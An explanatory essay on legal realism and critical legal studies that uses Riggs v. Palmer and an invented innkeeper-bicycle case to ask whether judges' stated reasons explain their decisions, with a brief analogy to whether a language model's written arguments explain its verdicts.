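# Do judges' stated reasons explain their decisions? Legal realism, critical legal studies, and what they imply for trusting an AI system's philosophical arguments

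## What were the realists and the critical scholars disputing?

The legal realists, an American movement of the 1920s and 1930s, held that legal doctrine (roughly, the rules and past rulings that lawyers accept as authoritative) does not by itself explain what courts decide. Members of critical legal studies, a movement of the 1970s and 1980s, went further and claimed that legal argument can support opposed results and hides political choice. Both movements criticized a familiar picture of judging, in which the judge finds the rule that covers the case, applies it to the facts, and records those steps in the written reasons. The dispute is over how much those reasons explain why one side won.

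### One case, and the words for its parts

Most of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York inheritance case. In 1880 Francis Palmer, a farmer, made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was sixteen and afraid that his grandfather would change the will, poisoned him. A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder. The daughters sued to stop him from inheriting. The question, as the judge who wrote the leading ruling put it, was "can he have it?" (City Tech OpenLab, *Riggs v. Palmer (1889)*, 2024).

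New York's statutes on making and revoking wills contained no exception for murderers, and the daughters lost at the first stage. They appealed to the New York Supreme Court, which despite its name is not the state's highest court. Three of its judges ruled against them in 1887, in *Preston v. Palmer*. The judges suggested that lawmakers might want to bar murderers from inheriting from their victims, but held that a court could not do it for them. The daughters appealed again, to the Court of Appeals, and in 1889 five of its seven judges ruled in their favour.

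The decision is that Elmer does not get the farm. The opinion is the text in which the court gives its reasons. Judge Earl wrote it for the majority, and the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* sets out the argument at length. Earl conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer, but he wrote that the lawmakers could never have intended that. He added that old maxims of the common law, the law judges have built up case by case, forbid anyone to profit from his own wrong. He also cited a precedent, an earlier decision that courts treat as authority for later ones. In 1886 the United States Supreme Court had held that a man who insures someone's life and then murders that person cannot collect the money.

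Judge Gray dissented. He argued that the legislature had specified exactly how a will may be altered or revoked, and had left courts no room to add other ways. He also argued that taking the farm from Elmer would increase a punishment that the criminal law had already fixed. Earl and Gray drew on the same doctrine, which is the body of statutes, maxims and precedents together with the accepted ways of reading them.

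### The picture under attack

Gray's dissent is a fair example of formalism, the view (or style of judging) on which outcomes follow from legal rules and facts without appeal to policy, morality or sympathy. The case for Elmer can be put as a deduction: a valid, unrevoked will takes effect; Francis Palmer's will was valid and unrevoked; therefore it takes effect. Gray wrote that he would have liked to side with conscience, but that the matter was outside its domain.

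Few people defend the crudest version of formalism, the idea that judging is nothing but mechanical deduction. Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, calls this "vulgar formalism" and contrasts it with a sophisticated kind. Sophisticated formalists grant that it takes skill to find the right rule, interpret it and pick out the facts that matter, and that competent lawyers will disagree. They still maintain that, at least across some important range of contested cases, the legitimate legal reasons justify only one outcome, and that a judge can reach it without going outside the law to morality or political philosophy.

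At least in form, Earl's opinion fits that description about as well as Gray's. Earl presented the lawmakers' intention and the maxims as law already in force, and the result as what they required. He did not say that existing law left the case unsettled and that he was choosing the outcome. Leiter observes that judges still write this way. This way of writing, more than any theory, made the realists suspicious.

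### The two movements

Some judges had anticipated the realists. According to *American Legal Realism* (Fuller, 1934), a critical survey by a law professor writing as the movement unfolded, the realists liked to trace their movement to an 1897 address by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice. Benjamin Cardozo, who sat on the same New York court that had decided *Riggs*, was candid about his own work in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921). He wrote that some judges do little more than match a case against the nearest precedent, as one matches a colour against samples. In his view, the serious work begins when no precedent matches and the judge has to make law. Inherited instincts and old convictions, many of which the judge could not name, then help to settle the choice.

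Fuller wrote that realism flourished in the five years or so before 1934. He considered Karl Llewellyn, a scholar of commercial law, its most representative figure and a moderate. Llewellyn later argued that decisions on appeal are more regular than the rules alone would suggest. Jerome Frank, a practising lawyer, brought in psychology. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge, wrote that judges start from a hunch. Max Radin worked on the reading of statutes and Herman Oliphant on precedent, while Felix Cohen, trained in philosophy as well as law, criticized legal concepts themselves. They disagreed a good deal, and Llewellyn denied that they were a group.

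Fuller compared what they thought judges were doing to torturing a suspect for a confession. Medieval law allowed a conviction only on certain kinds of proof, chiefly a confession, so a judge who had made up his mind on other evidence put the accused on the rack to get one. Fuller wrote that the modern judge often decides on "non-technical" grounds and then tortures the doctrine until it yields an acceptable basis for the result. This is usually called rationalization, which means giving reasons for a conclusion one reached on other grounds.

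The two movements disagreed about which other grounds explain judges' decisions. Leiter points out that the classic realist studies, such as Llewellyn's on sales and Underhill Moore's on banking, do not consider a judge's party or ideology. The realists looked instead for norms of fairness and efficiency, often taken from the normal practice of merchants or bankers. The critical scholars looked to politics, though not mainly party politics. They thought that judges settle what doctrine leaves open by drawing on half-formed moral and political philosophies. Leiter names a 1976 article by Duncan Kennedy as the classic statement of this view. Other main figures among the critical scholars included the social theorist Roberto Unger, the property scholar Joseph Singer, and the constitutional lawyer Mark Tushnet.

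Dagan (2018), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, objects that Leiter's version of realism understates how open the realists thought doctrine was and wrongly reduces their programme to a description of how judges decide.

### Were there any formalists?

Tamanaha (2010), in *Unsupported Assertions About the Formalist Age*, a defence of his book on the subject, argues that the usual history of the realists is largely false. In that history, American lawyers from the 1870s to the 1920s believed that the law was complete and consistent and that judges deduced single right answers from it, until the realists discredited this belief. Tamanaha had collected dozens of statements from the 1870s to the 1910s in which judges, deans and leaders of the bar admitted that precedents conflict and that judges sometimes work backwards from results. William Hammond, a law school dean, made the realists'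 charge some forty years before they did, writing in 1881 that the authorities in an opinion often had very little to do with the decision and "perhaps have only been looked up after that decision was reached".

Tamanaha also complained that theorists who describe what the formalists believed almost never quote one. If there really was a formalist age, he argued, many avowals of formalism should be easy to find, and he invited his critics to produce a few.

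Leiter agreed that the evidence puts the burden of proof on any historian who says that nineteenth-century jurists generally thought that judging was mechanical or that judges never make law. But he doubted that the quotations were typical. He noted that anyone could compile attacks on free markets from the prominent journals of the past thirty years, and it would still make sense to call those years neoliberal. One needs to know how colleagues received such remarks, and whether the remarks were as common in 1880 as they became by 1930. Hammond called his own claim "a bold and harsh statement", which suggests that he expected resistance, and he made it while arguing that full-time academics should take over legal education. Leiter also found nothing in the collection that bears on sophisticated formalism, the view that doctrine justifies a single answer even though finding it takes judgment.

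*Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy 2021) helps to meet Tamanaha's challenge by identifying two proponents of the orthodox view whom the realists were keen to attack. Joseph Beale held that judges discover law rather than make it, and that the law has no gaps. Christopher Columbus Langdell, whose conception of legal science shaped American legal education, held that lawyers can answer legal questions by methods largely independent of other kinds of inquiry. The realists therefore had real opponents, but two professors are not enough to show that the view was typical of their era.

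The aftermath of *Riggs* provides evidence of what courts did rather than what lawyers said in speeches. William B. Meyer (2024), in *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*, reports that for about thirty years most state courts that faced a murdering heir refused to follow the New York decision, partly because of prevailing beliefs about what courts may properly do. That looks a lot like formalism in practice, though only in one narrow area of law.

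Quotations probably cannot settle how common formalism was in 1890, but the philosophical dispute does not depend on the answer. In the comments under Tamanaha's post, Leiter replied that he had been describing a theory of judging, whose plausibility does not depend on who once held it. Tamanaha had already granted that such theories should be evaluated on their merits.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

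Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating four questions as one: whether the accepted legal materials determine the legal answer, whether the stated reasons caused the decision, whether an outsider could have predicted it, and whether the reasons are any good. The Palmer case shows that these questions can have very different answers.

The ten judges who heard the dispute on appeal split evenly, with three in the lower court and two in the higher for Elmer, and five for his aunts. The split does not prove that the law left the case open, since five of the judges may simply have been wrong. Gray thought the statutes settled it. Cardozo, looking back, thought the principles conflicted. Elmer was favoured by the principles that a valid will is binding and that civil courts may not add to the penalties for crime, but the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong counted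 against him. If nothing in the law ranks one of these principles above the others, the case shows what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* calls rational indeterminacy, meaning that the legitimate legal reasons do not justify one outcome over its rivals.

Studying the statutes cannot show what moved the five judges. Meyer argues that they bent the law because of a fact that appears nowhere in the court's decision. Instead of giving Elmer the usual life sentence, the trial court had sent him to the state's new reformatory at Elmira, which paroled him in 1886. Meyer hypothesizes that the judges found it intolerable that he should be free so soon and have the farm too. The surviving evidence allows only limited tests of this. Gray's warning in the dissent that "we may not say that it was an insufficient punishment" is a hint in its favour, since it would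 be odd to insist on this if nobody had been thinking otherwise. Cardozo admired the decision, but he too placed its cause outside the logic of the principles, in the judges' conviction that one path led to justice. On either account there was causal indeterminacy, meaning that the legal reasons were not enough to explain why the judges decided as they did.

Whether a case is predictable is a separate question from whether doctrine settles it. A lawyer advising the daughters in 1888, knowing the statute and their two defeats, might well have told them to give up. Someone with no legal knowledge but a good sense of how people feel about a poisoner who collects his victim's property might have made a better prediction. If every judge shared that feeling, such cases would be entirely predictable even where doctrine left them open. Today the outcome is easy to predict because the rule in *Riggs*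 is settled law in New York.

The quality of a reason also doesn't depend on whether it moved anybody. Even if Meyer is right about the sentence, the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong could still be an excellent reason for refusing Elmer the farm, and a judge who had never heard of the reformatory could rely on it honestly. Lawyers have changed their minds about Earl's argument while its text stayed the same. Leading scholars at first dismissed it as untenable, but Cardozo and later the philosopher Ronald Dworkin held it up as a model. Meyer thinks the reasoning was unsound in 1889 and that later developments in the law happened to make it valid. He also thinks the court could have reached a just result more soundly through its equity powers, which let it stop people from using legal rights unfairly. The same court took that route in 1896.

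A language model is a computer program trained on a vast quantity of text to write replies to questions. If someone asks it whether it is wrong to create a person who will suffer, it can write pages of argument that end in a verdict, sometimes after a chain of thought, which is text it writes on the way to its answer. The result reads much like a judicial opinion, and a reader can likewise ask whether the premises settle the matter, whether the written steps produced the verdict, whether the model's verdicts are predictable, and whether the argument is sound.

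## How can settled doctrine leave a case open?

The judges in the Palmer case may have split only because some of them made a mistake. The realists raised a more troubling possibility, that two lawyers can both use the accepted methods of legal argument correctly and still disagree about who should win. Their arguments for this draw on different parts of legal practice, so it helps to try them on one small case.

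Suppose a state's 1850 statute makes innkeepers pay for the loss of trunks, bags, boxes and other articles that a guest has placed in their charge. Before the statute, an innkeeper there had to pay only if he had been careless. The state's highest court has applied the statute once, after a porter took a guest's trunk at the door and left it in the yard, where it was stolen. The court made the innkeeper pay, explaining that whatever a guest brings onto the premises is in the innkeeper's charge. Now a woman arrives by bicycle and locks it in the yard without telling anyone, and by morning it is gone. Nobody at the inn was careless. Does the inn have to pay?

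### Narrow and broad readings of a precedent

In *The Bramble Bush*, Llewellyn (1930) told law students that there are two doctrines of precedent. On the strict view, a judge has the power to decide only the dispute in front of him. A later court may therefore go back to the facts of the old case, work out what the earlier court had to decide, and disregard the rest of the opinion. At the extreme, lawyers call this confining a case to its particular facts. Llewellyn's exaggerated example was a rule that holds only for "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars". A court that confines a case this narrowly has in effect overruled it without admitting it.

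On the loose view, the earlier court settled every point on which it chose to rest its decision, no matter how broadly it stated the point or how little the facts required it. Lawyers who argue this way may quote a sentence from an old opinion without mentioning the dispute behind it. They often rely even on dicta, remarks the court did not need to make to decide the case.

Llewellyn compared the strict view to a surgeon's knife, used to cut away unwelcome precedents, and the loose view to a springboard, used to extend welcome ones. He regarded both as "recognized, legitimate, honorable" and thought a judge might well use both in the same opinion. He advised students to read every case for the broadest rule a friendly court could draw from it, and again for the narrowest rule a hostile court would have to accept.

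The trunk case settles the bicycle dispute if it is read loosely, because the guest brought the bicycle onto the premises. A strict reading leaves the dispute open, because a porter had taken the trunk and the court did not need to discuss things that guests put in the yard themselves.

Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, rejected the charge that this amounts to "twisting" precedent. He argued that the charge assumes a precedent has one single meaning, which the whole experience of case law contradicts. He also thought the double doctrine useful because it lets the law change while still relying on past decisions. But limiting a case to its facts takes skill, so a weak judge tends to remain bound by precedents that a stronger judge could avoid.

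### One decision, many rules

Even a lawyer who sticks to the facts of an old case has to decide how to describe them. Oliphant's *A Return to Stare Decisis* (1928), named for the practice of following past decisions, considers a father who persuades his daughter to break her promise to marry. The jilted man sues the father and loses. That result fits the rule that fathers may persuade their daughters to break such promises. It fits progressively broader rules just as well, such as that parents may do this with their children, that anyone may persuade anyone to break an engagement, or that anyone may persuade anyone to break any promise. The decision alone does not determine which of these rules a later court should apply.

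Real courts have stated the rule at different levels of generality. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (1928) protected parents who break up a child's engagement, provided they do not resort to slander, libel or fraud, but wrote that any other outsider who interfered maliciously would be liable. Some other American courts adopted a broader rule that protected friends too, partly because they feared lawsuits between rivals in love.

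The trunk case has a ladder of its own. The innkeeper's duty to pay might extend to:

1. a trunk that his porter has taken from a guest;
2. any luggage that his staff have taken from a guest;
3. any belongings that his staff have taken from a guest;
4. any belongings that a guest has brought onto the premises.

The guest with the bicycle wins only under the rule on the fourth rung. If a case has five features that might matter, and a rule can keep or drop each of them, then one decision is consistent with 2⁵, or 32, different rules. Describing a feature more generally, such as by replacing "trunk" with "luggage", adds more. Later decisions eliminate some of these rules. For example, if the court later rejected a claim for a coat that a guest had left in the dining room, the fourth rung would be hard to defend. But new disputes tend to arise over questions the old decisions left open.

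Oliphant had made a similar point in 1923 with a commercial example, recounted in *実践としてのリーガル・リアリズム* (Kikuchi, 2021), a study of his work. A carmaker agrees to buy all the tyres it needs next year from one seller at a fixed price. The price of rubber rises and the seller refuses to deliver, arguing that there was no contract because the carmaker might have needed no tyres and so had promised nothing. One general rule sums up the agreements that courts have found definite enough to enforce, and another sums up those they have found too vague. The tyre agreement lies between the two groups, and a court could easily apply either rule to it. Oliphant wanted the choice to depend on research into how business works. For instance, if manufacturers generally have to fix their costs before they can fix their output, such agreements are useful and courts have a reason to enforce them.

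In *The Common Law Tradition*, his 1960 book on appeals, Llewellyn complained that Oliphant "wholly misses the guidance in an appellate opinion" (quoted in *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules*, 2022). The objection is fair, because a court normally states its rule at some level of generality and so picks a rung on Oliphant's ladder. The court in the trunk case picked the fourth. The ladder leaves a case open mainly when a later court is also free to say that the earlier one put its rule too broadly, which the strict view of precedent allows.

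Judges still take the underlying problem seriously. Lord Leggatt, of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, has said that without precedents a judge would just be sitting under a palm tree doing whatever seemed right. He considers it a fundamental question what it means to follow precedents when every case has different facts.

### Opposed rules for reading statutes

Statutes can also leave a case open, even though their words are fixed, because lawyers read them using canons, traditional maxims of interpretation that can conflict. Llewellyn's 1950 article ends with a list of twenty-eight canons, each set against another that points the opposite way. He called the two sides "thrust" and "parry". One thrust is "If language is plain and unambiguous it must be given effect", and its parry is "Not when literal interpretation would lead to absurd or mischievous consequences". Gray and Earl had roughly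 this argument over the murderer's inheritance. Another thrust is "Exceptions not made cannot be read", and its parry is that the letter of a law is only its "bark", or outer covering.

Two of the pairs apply to the bicycle. One canon limits general words at the end of a list to things of the same kind as the listed items, which would confine "other articles" to luggage. The opposing canon is "General words must operate on something", and that reading would leave little for "other articles" to cover, since trunks, bags and boxes already include nearly all luggage. In the second pair, one canon forbids courts to extend statutes that depart from the common law, as this statute did by making careful innkeepers pay. The other requires courts to read a statute liberally if its purpose is to remedy some problem.

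Scholars generally treated Llewellyn's list as devastating, but Sinclair (2006), in *Only a Sith Thinks Like That*, complained that nobody had checked it. He examined the first seven pairs, using only materials available in 1950. He argued that a canon sums up common reasoning about what the legislature intended, and that a court should not use it where that reasoning does not apply. The first thrust, for example, is that a statute cannot go beyond its text. But the case Llewellyn cited for it concerned a narrower presumption, that one statute does not encroach on another further than its purpose requires. That presumption leaves much room for the parry, which allows courts to go beyond the text to carry out a statute's purpose. Sinclair also doubted that everything on the list deserved to be called a canon.

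Sinclair would have a court ask what the legislators of 1850 were trying to do. The guest has the better case if they wanted to protect travellers who cannot guard their property while they sleep, and the inn does if they were worried about porters losing the things they handled. Good evidence of their purpose would settle which canons apply. Llewellyn anticipated part of this reply when he wrote that a lawyer has to win acceptance for a canon by showing that it makes good sense of the situation. But he added that courts increasingly have to apply ageing statutes to circumstances that nobody foresaw, and bicycles were uncommon in 1850. Sinclair's method probably works best for disputes over recent statutes with good records.

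### Two opinions about a bicycle

A judge who favoured the guest could argue as follows that the inn must pay. This court held in the trunk case that whatever a guest brings onto the premises is in the innkeeper's charge, and this guest brought her bicycle onto the premises. A bicycle is an article, and the words "other articles" would add almost nothing if they covered only luggage, because the legislature had already listed trunks, bags and boxes. The statute exists to remedy the helplessness of travellers, and courts read remedial statutes generously.

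A judge who favoured the inn could answer that a porter had taken charge of the trunk in the trunk case, so the court did not need to consider property that guests stow themselves, and its broader remark is not binding. The judge could add that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind, and that a bicycle is not luggage. The judge could also argue that courts should read the statute narrowly because it makes innkeepers pay without fault, which the common law did not, and could reject the guest's claim on these grounds.

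Both judges have reported the precedent accurately and used methods that lawyers accept. A colleague with the deciding vote would need a reason that neither the trunk case nor the canons provide, perhaps a view about whether guests or innkeepers can more easily prevent theft. Because the case is invented, it shows only that this can happen, not how often it happens in real courts.

### Sixty-four ways to treat a precedent

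Llewellyn looked for such evidence in published opinions. In a 1950 article, he reported finding twenty-six distinct ways of handling a court's own earlier cases in a single day's output from one of the best state courts, often three to six in one opinion. He considered all twenty-six correct. By 1960 his list had grown to sixty-four, and he called it "above all incomplete".

*A Study of "The Common Law Tradition"* (Becht, 1962), a long review of Llewellyn's 1960 book, describes how Llewellyn grouped his sixty-four techniques for handling precedent. Thirty-two are ways of following a precedent, ranging from plain obedience to expanding or redirecting a rule without openly changing it. Sixteen are ways of avoiding a precedent, including narrowing it and "killing" it. The remaining sixteen involve making a fresh start from old materials or bringing in new sources and techniques. Becht thought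 the list persuasive because a lawyer would recognize every item, even without being able to give an example of each. Llewellyn classed some of the ways of avoiding precedent as illegitimate, so he did not think a court could do just anything with an earlier case.

Courts have many techniques for handling precedent, but dramatic escapes from it seem to be the exception. In a random sample from Illinois, Llewellyn counted thirty-nine plain citations of earlier cases as authority and only fifteen uses of all the other techniques together. By that count, the court simply followed precedent a little over seventy per cent of the time. Spot checks suggested that the plain citations were accurate. Llewellyn warned against reading too much into these figures, because a court that appears merely to follow an old case can still shift the meaning of a word or classify the facts in a new way.

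A technique that is formally available can also be out of the question in practice. Llewellyn wrote in 1950 that a disputed point always has more than one correct answer available, but that in about six appeals out of ten the court sees the sensible result so clearly that it lines up the authorities almost automatically. He also thought that a court uses its leeway properly only when it is trying to reach what it honestly regards as a sensible result. He later used the term "steadying factors" for the features of appellate courts that keep their decisions regular despite this leeway.

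### Frank's doubts about facts

All these arguments take the facts for granted, but Frank thought most of the uncertainty lay in the facts. *Are Judges Human?* (Frank, 1931) describes a landlord who wants a tenant out when the lease ends. The lease and the law are clear, but the tenant may produce a forged letter, or a witness who honestly misremembers a conversation, as proof that the landlord agreed to renew. If the judge or jury believes this evidence, the tenant stays.

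Frank was replying to the legal scholar John Dickinson, who had argued that some rules decide cases without any discretion. Where a will needs two witnesses and has only one, Dickinson wrote, the rule works "with the deadly inevitability of a guillotine". Frank answered that the rule really starts with "If the judge thinks". For example, a will may have two signatures, and someone may claim that one is forged. Dickinson had granted this, but maintained that such questions do not arise in the great majority of cases and that clear rules keep many disputes out of court. Frank replied that a precise rule can serve as a "perjury chart", because it shows a dishonest party exactly what to swear to.

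He illustrated the danger with a story about a dispute over a house. The judge announced what words from the dead owner would win the case "in the light of these Missouri decisions". A maid then returned to the witness stand and recalled that the owner, old Mr Jones, had begun his promise to his daughter with that phrase. Neither Frank nor Dickinson had figures on how often testimony is wrong. Frank relied on his own experience and on conversations with trial lawyers and judges.

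In a new preface to *Law and the Modern Mind*, Frank (1949), by then a federal judge, divided the realists into rule sceptics, with Llewellyn as the leading example, and fact sceptics like himself. The rule sceptics hoped to find regularities in how upper courts behave and use them to predict decisions. Frank thought this would help few clients, because most lawsuits depend on conflicting testimony. A trial judge may unconsciously dislike deep voices or thick eyeglasses, and nobody could discover this in advance. Appeals seldom correct the resulting errors, because the upper court sees only a printed record, not the witnesses. Frank added that judges often arrive at the whole decision at once instead of finding the facts first and then applying the rule.

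Suppose the guest testifies that a porter told her to leave her bicycle in the yard, and the porter denies it. If the trial judge believes her, even the strict reading of the trunk case begins to favour her. A judge who wanted her to win could therefore do it by accepting her account, without changing the law, and an appeal court would be unlikely to notice.

Still, Frank's argument mostly concerns prediction. If a court reaches the wrong result because it believes a forged letter, the law of leases clearly settled the case on the actual facts and did not leave it open. Frank conceded that when the parties agree on the facts, able lawyers usually guess the result correctly.

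### How far the arguments reach

In the bicycle case, a court could find for the guest or for the inn, but no competent lawyer could argue from the same materials that the guest owes the inn a bicycle or that the porter must go to prison. The case illustrates underdeterminacy, in which doctrine rules out some outcomes but leaves more than one open. It does not support strong indeterminacy, the claim that lawyers can use doctrine to justify any outcome in any case.

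It is also the sort of dispute that people appeal. A guest who had handed her suitcase to the porter would win on every reading considered above, and the inn would probably pay without a lawsuit. Since few people will pay for an appeal they are sure to lose, the opinions that law professors study contain an unusually high share of open questions. Llewellyn made this point in *The Theory of Rules*, a book he began in 1938 and never finished. Michael Green, reviewing it in the online journal Jotwell in 2013, notes that Llewellyn repeatedly insisted that rules can and often do guide judges to a decision.

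Green finds that a number of realists rejected the larger claim in print during the 1930s. It is less clear that Frank did, because he wrote in 1930 that judges exercise discretion in almost all cases. Green suggests that Frank meant partly that judges can adjust the facts, and partly that no rule, however clear, relieves a judge of moral responsibility for applying it. In a later preface, Frank protested that he had never thought courts were free to ignore precedents or the language of statutes, which supports a moderate reading. Felix Cohen was among those who rejected the larger claim outright. According to *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules*, he saw a large realm of uncertainty in the law, but also a "significant body of predictable uniformity in the behavior of courts", which any theory of judging would have to explain.

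## Do judges decide first and find the reasons afterwards?

When doctrine would let a court find for either the guest or the inn, something else must decide the case. The realists wanted to know what, and one way to find out was to listen to judges describe their own work. The most candid account came from Joseph Hutcheson, who had practised law for eighteen years and then been a federal trial judge in southern Texas for eleven.

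### The judge who waited for a hunch

In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) recalled a difficult case from his days as a young lawyer. The judge, a learned man, announced that he would take the case away, brood over it and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson thought this was a poor joke, because his university had taught him that judges decide by cold logic. He admitted that he then had a "slot machine mind", always looking for the compartment into which a case would drop. By the time he wrote the article, he decided cases the same way as the old judge.

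The judge begins by reading and rereading everything both sides have submitted, and tries to make sense of the passages of law they rely on, which often seem to conflict. If the case is plain, he decides it more or less offhand. If it depends on a fine point of law or fact, he broods over it, lets his imagination play, and waits for the hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding" that connects the question with the decision. Then he goes through the rules and categories that might apply, picks those that support the result he wants, and writes the opinion.

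The hunch comes only after the judge has studied the record thoroughly, so it is not a snap judgment. Hutcheson also thought a judge's hunches differ from a lawyer's. A lawyer already knows which side has to win and pursues only the hunches that help that side, while a judge has no client and can follow a hunch whichever side it favors.

He used collisions at sea as an example. Each crew swears that the other ship was at fault, and in his experience the smartest liars often made the most convincing witnesses. So he reconciled as much of the testimony as he could, then replayed the collision in his mind with everyone where they said they had been. If the events didn't fit together, he replayed it again until he had a hunch about an arrangement that worked. This kind of hunch is tested to some extent, because it has to fit a large body of evidence.

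One of his patent cases had no such test. A device deserves a patent only if it shows real invention, beyond the ordinary skill of a mechanic. One side argued that this device was invention of the highest order, and the other that it was a mere mechanical improvement. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would read everything and then wait, and that if the device contained a flash of invention, his mind would flash in answer. He got his hunch and found that the device was a true invention and that the other side had infringed the patent. He then wrote, or as he put it "bewordled", his opinion to support the hunch. One of the lawyers believed in hunches and liked the result, the other believed in words and liked the opinion, and both sides accepted the decision.

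Hutcheson insisted that he was describing the judgment and not the "apologia", the text in which a judge explains or excuses a decision. He saw nothing shameful in the difference. He had known judges with excellent hunches who could not explain them, and higher courts hardly ever upheld their decisions for the reasons the judges had given.

Other judges had said similar things in private. Frank quotes a letter by Chancellor Kent, a celebrated American judge of a century earlier. Kent wrote that he mastered the facts and saw where justice lay before he searched the legal authorities, where he "almost always found principles suited to my view of the case".

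A judge can report that a hunch came before the opinion, but not what produced the hunch. Hutcheson had read the briefs and the precedents before his hunch arrived, and they may well have shaped it. If so, the legal reasons did cause the decision, though he could not observe how. More than thirty years later he complained that his title had misled people. According to Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, he explained that he had never meant that judges could disregard precedents whenever abstract justice seemed to favour the other side.

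### Searching for an answer and setting it out

Part of the gap between a judge's thinking and the finished opinion has an innocent explanation. In *Logical Method and Law*, the philosopher John Dewey (1924) distinguished the logic of search and inquiry from the logic of exposition. He observed that people start thinking from a confused situation and a vague idea of one or more possible conclusions, rather than from premises. They then look for rules and facts that would support one of those conclusions or help them choose, so the premises and the conclusion take shape together. For example, a lawyer who learns a new fact may turn to a different rule, which makes other facts look important.

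A court starts explaining its decision once it is no longer in doubt. It then has to show that the decision is not arbitrary and indicate how it will treat similar cases, and neither task requires it to recount how it reached the decision.

Dewey illustrated the difference with the textbook argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. The Athenians who tried Socrates had to decide whether he should die at a particular time and in a particular way, not whether he was mortal. They could not deduce the answer from any general truth about mortality. An argument in this form presents the results of thinking but leaves out the work of finding premises worth using.

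He did not conclude that reasons are only for show. He thought it likely that logic developed because people had to justify their decisions to others, and that they only later began to demand justifications from themselves. But he thought that courts, because they must appear impersonal, are tempted to replace the thinking that actually led to a conclusion with phrases that look rigorous and give an illusion of certainty.

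Max Radin was blunter in a 1925 article, which Hutcheson summarizes with approval. In Radin's account, a judge hears the case, feels that one result is desirable, and then looks for a legal category that will produce it. He finds that result desirable because his training, experience and general outlook lead him to think it ought to follow in law from the facts. His real struggle is to state acceptable reasons for it.

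Dewey's thinker and Radin's judge both work backwards, but in Dewey's account the search for premises can still change the conclusion. Radin's judge has already settled on the result when he starts looking for a category, which is much closer to rationalization. It therefore matters whether real judges are more like Dewey's thinker or Radin's judge.

### Frank on where hunches come from

Frank thought Hutcheson's report was roughly true of all judges. In *Law and the Modern Mind*, he argued that if decisions rest on hunches, then whatever produces the hunches makes the law. Legal rules help produce them. A judge's political, economic and moral views do too, but Frank thought these categories were far too crude, since a judge's politics may incline him toward one side and his affection for a particular person toward the other. He wrote that a judge's decisions are the outcome of his entire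 life history.

Frank's most interesting evidence came from court decisions rather than from what judges said about themselves. A Professor Tulin had compared how different states dealt with drunken drivers who sped and badly injured someone. Courts in some states, such as Georgia, convicted these drivers of assault with intent to kill, on the theory that extreme recklessness amounts to intent. Courts in others, such as Iowa, held that the crime requires an actual purpose to kill. Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was mild and Iowa's was stiff, so drivers received about the same punishment in both states despite the different definitions of intent. Frank inferred that the courts had started from the punishment they thought adequate and then chosen the definition that allowed it.

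The inference is plausible, though the influence could have run the other way. Iowa's legislature may have set a stiff penalty for reckless driving because its courts read the assault statute narrowly. If Frank was right, the Georgia opinions would mislead a lawyer who believed their stated reasons. The lawyer might conclude that recklessness equals intent and expect the same ruling for other reckless acts, even where the ordinary penalty was already severe.

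Frank also cited a survey of New York City magistrates from 1914 to 1916. One magistrate discharged only one of 546 people charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty. The differences were so embarrassing that the court stopped publishing the comparison. The magistrates may have seen different sorts of defendants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Frank drew on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget to explain why judges notice so little of this. Piaget had found that young children who are asked how they reached an answer cannot retrace their steps, and instead invent a method that would have led to it. Frank thought that law revives such childish attitudes in adults by standing in for a father's authority. The part about fathers is speculative, but judges could invent accounts of their own reasoning even if it is wrong.

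In *Are Judges Human?*, Frank warned that students who are taught that law consists only of rules will, if they become judges, pretend to think that way and deceive themselves as well as others. His remedy was self-examination, and he hoped that judges might one day annotate their opinions with the experiences that had swayed them. He did not think outsiders could do this for them, and he rejected a colleague's claim that one can infer a judge's life from the wording of his opinions.

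Even Frank thought that the search for reasons could change a decision. He wrote that a person who cannot find acceptable arguments for a conclusion will drop it and look for another, "unless he is arbitrary or mad". In a footnote he added that rules help judges check their hunches and sometimes suggest hunches to them. He was sure Hutcheson would agree.

### A vaccine drawn from a hat

Even if Hutcheson and Frank described judges correctly, the judges' decisions may still be justified. Richard Wasserstrom made this reply in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). Anderson's doctoral thesis, *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making* (1992), sets out the reply in detail and criticizes it.

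Wasserstrom imagines a scientist who announces a vaccine against cancer and explains that he chose it by writing a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. This is a ridiculous way to choose a formula, but it doesn't affect whether the vaccine works, which has to be tested. Wasserstrom argued that the realists had likewise studied discovery, or how judges reach their conclusions, while the formalists had studied justification, or whether the reasons support those conclusions. Judges give the justification in their opinions. A hunch can never count as a reason in an opinion, but it does no harm if it leads a judge to a conclusion that good reasons support.

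Wasserstrom also thought that the realists had drawn the wrong lesson from the limits of logic. Holmes had remarked that one can give any conclusion a logical form, and he was right, because a determined judge can always find some premise from which the desired result follows. But Wasserstrom pointed out that a judge can have good or bad reasons for accepting a premise, even though formal logic does not supply them, so a choice that logic leaves open need not be arbitrary.

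Llewellyn, although a realist, held much the same view of what opinions are for. In a passage from his 1960 book quoted by Becht, he wrote that "only by happenstance will an opinion accurately report the process of deciding", and that reporting it is not really a function of the opinion. Becht explains that an opinion should state the facts, rules, principles and policies on which the decision rests, and should usually leave out the blundering by which the judge arrived at them. He thought that some of the venom in attacks on judges came from the contrast between tidy opinions and untidy thinking. On Llewellyn's view, there is nothing wrong with this contrast. Hutcheson's patent opinion was not an account of how he had made up his mind, so it could not be a false one.

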